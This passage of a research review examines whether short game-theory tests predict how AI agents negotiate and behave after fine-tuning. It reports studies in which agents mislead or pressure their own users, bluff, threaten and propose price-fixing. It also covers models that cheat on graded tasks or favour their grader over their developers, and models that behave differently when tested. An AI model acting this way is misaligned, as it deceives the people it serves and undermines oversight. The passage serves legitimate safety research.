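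Lowering both a and b by d lowers the long-run rate by d/(1 − a + b), which here is about nine times d. For a player that hardly reacts to its partner, with a at 0.6 and b at 0.4, the same 5-point change lowers the long-run rate only from 50% to 44%. So the effect of a small change in training depends on how strongly the model responds to its partner, which a one-shot test doesn't measure.

Testers could measure a and b with scripted histories and use the formula to predict cooperation in long games, but the prediction needs very precise inputs. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after cooperation and 5% after defection. With those rates, the formula gives a cooperation rate that falls to 42% when two copies play a long game. But the 93% figure pools several games and includes final rounds, where Opus cooperated less. If the true rate after cooperation were 98%,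 the result would be 71%. Estimating a rate near 93% to within one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent decisions. The formula also assumes that players react only to the last round, but *The Memory Curse* found that many models respond to much older defections.

### The same model in another setting

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is informative only if everything else stays the same, which it rarely does. Developers test the starting model in a laboratory harness, then deploy the fine-tuned one with real users, real money and other companies' agents. Three studies from 2026 changed such conditions without any further training, and behaviour often changed as much as people say it does after fine-tuning.

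Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that had only a written description of their user's preferences with agents that could also consult the user while negotiating. Both sides of each negotiation ran on the same model, and at most one side had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 11,200 runs of seven games with eight models, the side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Its agent was also about twice as likely to treat the other side badly, for example by threatening to turn to rival buyers who did not exist. In 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their own user.

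The extra money and the extra misconduct seem to have different causes. When the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain in earnings disappeared (−0.3%), but the extra misconduct persisted. When the user took part only in an opening consultation, the gain was 7.0%, so the money came largely from what users told their agents. The cause of the extra misconduct is less clear. Pan and colleagues ruled out longer conversations, but several of their categories cover mistakes as well as deceit. For example, an agent that misstates how much the other side has conceded may have lost track.

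A tester couldn't correct for a missing user by adding a fixed amount, because the effect varies so much:

| Change in earnings with a user | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a single good | +43.5% | +25.6% | +35.8% |
| Splitting $100 | +23.0% | +17.0% | +25.9% |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | +1.3% | −2.9% | −0.7% |
| Service contract | +37.9% | −22.9% | +19.2% |
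| All seven games | +19.0% | +1.7% | +13.7% |

The two Claude models moved in opposite directions on the service contract. If a company tested Haiku from a written brief, fine-tuned it on something harmless and then tested it with users present, the company could easily attribute a rise in earnings and misconduct to the training when the users had caused it.

Even multiplying all the points by ten can matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues (2026) had three older models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in five languages, with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Scaling doesn't alter the incentives. If the game had no fixed end, the lowest δ at which grim trigger could sustain cooperation would be (2 − 0)/(6 − 0), or one third, in all three versions.

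All three models cooperated less at the lowest stakes than at the two higher ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate rose by about 25 points, GPT-4o's rose by more, and Mistral Large's barely moved. Language made a comparable difference. The stakes changed cooperation the most in French, while in Vietnamese cooperation rose steadily and was among the highest at the top stakes. Huynh and colleagues think the rise reflects alignment training and human-like reasoning in the training data, but they tested only finished models, so their experiment can't identify the cause. In their results, a cooperation rate measured with payoffs of 0.2 and 0.6 poorly predicts the rate with payoffs of 20 and 60.

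The third study is the closest to commercial use. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), agents ran competing vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. Each started with $500, paid $2 a day and aimed for profit. They could email each other, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Of 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to fix retail prices or, most often, a false statement of fact. About three quarters of the individual agents' runs included at least one such email.

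The models' business performance did not predict how often they sent misaligned emails, and Li and colleagues found no sign that stronger models singled out weaker ones. With only thirteen models, they could have missed a moderate relation. An agent's circumstances were better predictors: its odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when it was replying to one, and 1.58 times as high when it was low on stock. For an agent with a 12.6% chance of sending one, odds 1.65 times as high mean a chance of about 19%. These are associations, so something else, such as a price war, could have caused both the stock shortages and the lies. But if reciprocity explains even part of the first association, a test with honest partners will understate how often an agent lies among dishonest ones.

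Tests may predict how models rank in a new setting better than they predict how often each model behaves a certain way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how models respond to warnings in tests and in production. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production. However, models that often reason about how a test works respected warnings more in production than in the test. The comparison offers some help in choosing between two starting models, but less in estimating how often the chosen one will misbehave, and it did not cover bargaining.

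### From short games to haggling

A few quick games would save testers a lot of work if they predicted how a model will negotiate, but there is little evidence that they do. Affonso concluded that cooperation and bargaining demands are separate traits, but based this mostly on models at the less cooperative end of the range.

Cook and colleagues give another reason for doubt. After measuring how models divide a sum of money, they had the models search for a job, accepting or rejecting wage offers that arrived one at a time. As in haggling, turning down an offer is a bet that a better one will follow. The models' divisions of money fitted a fairly consistent dislike of inequality. Their job-search decisions were harder to explain by any stable preference, and the researchers' attempts to steer them, by rewording the task or adjusting the model's internal activity, worked less reliably. Because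 the first task measures fairness and the second measures patience, the study doesn't test whether behaviour in one predicts behaviour in the other. Still, if preferences become less stable once a task has several steps, a profile drawn from one-step games is a weak basis for predicting behaviour in a long negotiation.

Simple measures taken from bargaining look more useful. Across Pan and colleagues' games, an agent's opening offer, which is easy to collect, correlated strongly with its final earnings. But the misconduct they recorded was uncorrelated with earnings, so a test that predicts earnings will be of little use for predicting misconduct.

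Nobody appears to have published a direct study of whether models' scores in short games predict their conduct in full negotiations. Such a study would run many models, or many checkpoints of one model, through a set of each.

### Pretraining and what later training does to it

All of these forecasts start from a finished assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences created earlier, in pretraining, last. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

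Each question in the test offered two courses of action and asked the model, as an AI, to choose one. In one question, an AI was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
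|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may reflect a lack of preference more than hostility, but random choice can't explain the 9%.

All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. The version trained on examples of good behaviour was still the best. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. Testing only the base models would have correctly predicted the best version but ranked these two in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training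 has a clearer target when the model has already been trained on many examples of bad behaviour. Each version was trained only once, so the change in order could also be due to chance.

The models then went through two kinds of further fine-tuning. The benefit of the good examples persisted through harmless training but did not protect against emergent misalignment. Models with very different scores beforehand were vulnerable to the same narrow fine-tuning, which the earlier test did not predict. How well a good score predicts later behaviour depends on how the model is trained next, which the people who ran the test usually don't know.

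### How far a lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment is also the clearest evidence that transfer is hard to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a stranger case, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds and it began to express nineteenth-century opinions, including that a woman's place is in the home. Few people would have thought to check for such opinions in a model trained to name birds.

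The same essay describes an Anthropic experiment with the opposite result. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the company's worst training tasks, which reward cheating. The model cheated freely on other graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot and behaved like the ordinary version in ungraded conversations. But when the prompt included a statement that a grader would score the answer, and the grader was visible in the set-up, the model did some of the things it had refused to do.

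Training on a narrow kind of bad conduct affects other behaviour more widely in some cases than in others. Training models to write insecure code affected their answers on many unrelated subjects, while training them to cheat on graded tasks affected only situations that looked like a graded test. Similarly, an agent trained for profit might bluff only when negotiating a price, or it might also become less honest with its own user. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured honesty only inside the haggling game, so their results are compatible with either outcome.

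An agent's behaviour in training can't settle how it will behave in a new environment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an old example in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, but as long as the coin stayed there, nobody could have told this apart from wanting the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 unfamiliar environments, and they say the field still lacks a principled way to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its training history.

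### Forecasts from the training signal

Some researchers have stopped looking for stable traits in the starting model and look instead at which traits the training will select. The idea comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose that an update multiplies the probability of each response by a weight w, which is larger for responses that earn more reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Let z be 1 for responses that show some trait, such as a false claim, and 0 for the rest. The share of responses with the trait then changes by

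Cov(w, z)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average weight. This is a simple form of the Price equation. A trait spreads if responses that show it tend to earn more, whether or not the trait is what earned the reward.

In another example with invented numbers, a seller exaggerates its costs in 20% of negotiations. It keeps 60% of the surplus when it exaggerates and 50% when it doesn't. Training weights each negotiation by the share the seller keeps, with no separate reward for exaggerating. The average weight is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52, so one update raises the rate of exaggeration to 0.12/0.52, or 23%. Ten updates with the same advantage would raise it to 61%.

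*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this in a toy model trained with GRPO. The reward depends on the quality of an action, and the actions also carry a trait that the reward ignores. The trait rises during training when it is positively correlated with quality and falls when the correlation is negative. The change reconstructed from the equation matches the observed change. The toy model also shows that a trait cannot rise or fall if none of the available actions displays it, however much it would increase the reward. Hua and colleagues had almost the same problem with their buyer, which rarely made a low opening offer before SFT.

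Before fine-tuning, the developer could therefore run the starting model in the planned training environment, with the planned reward and partner, and record how often it makes false claims and whether it gets a higher reward when it does. A prisoner's dilemma score, which measures a more general disposition, doesn't show either. A model that never bluffs in a thousand attempts is unlikely to learn bluffing from a short training run on reward alone. If it bluffs occasionally and gets a higher reward each time, the developer should expect it to bluff more after training.

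The equation is better at reconstructing a change from measurements made during training than at predicting it in advance, though. It calculates the next small change from a trait's current advantage, and training alters that advantage. For Liu, Chen and colleagues' buyer, whose opening offers fell, rose and fell again, a measurement at the start would have given the right direction for only about a dozen rounds of training. If the partner is learning too, the advantage can shift even faster.

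*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as finding out what the grader rewards and supplying it. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion using a toy model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if training was varied enough.

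In both cases the starting model affects the outcome, but through how often it uses particular strategies. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* makes the same point, describing "rich-get-richer" dynamics in which a strategy the model already uses frequently has more chances to earn reward, so a small early lead can decide the outcome. This might help explain why identical set-ups sometimes produce opposite dispositions, as in the failed runs of Piche and colleagues' reciprocating agents, although Piche and colleagues attributed those failures to a technical mismatch.

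Højmark and colleagues tested one such forecast in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They expected reinforcement learning on checkable results to make a model give more weight to its grader's preferences, because doing so helps it score well under almost any reward. They took four checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They then taught each checkpoint that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, and observed which preference it followed. As predicted, later checkpoints were more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. Apollo Research concludes that such training can produce models that act against their developers' intentions if they believe doing so will earn more reward.

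The forecast covered only the direction of the change, in a single run. Like the forecast of greedy play, it was based on an argument about the training rather than a test of the earliest checkpoint. The method would extend easily to negotiation. A developer could teach successive checkpoints of a selling agent that its grader counts only profit while its user wants honest dealing, and see whether later checkpoints bluff more. In this work, nobody seems to have tried to forecast a negotiator's behaviour yet.
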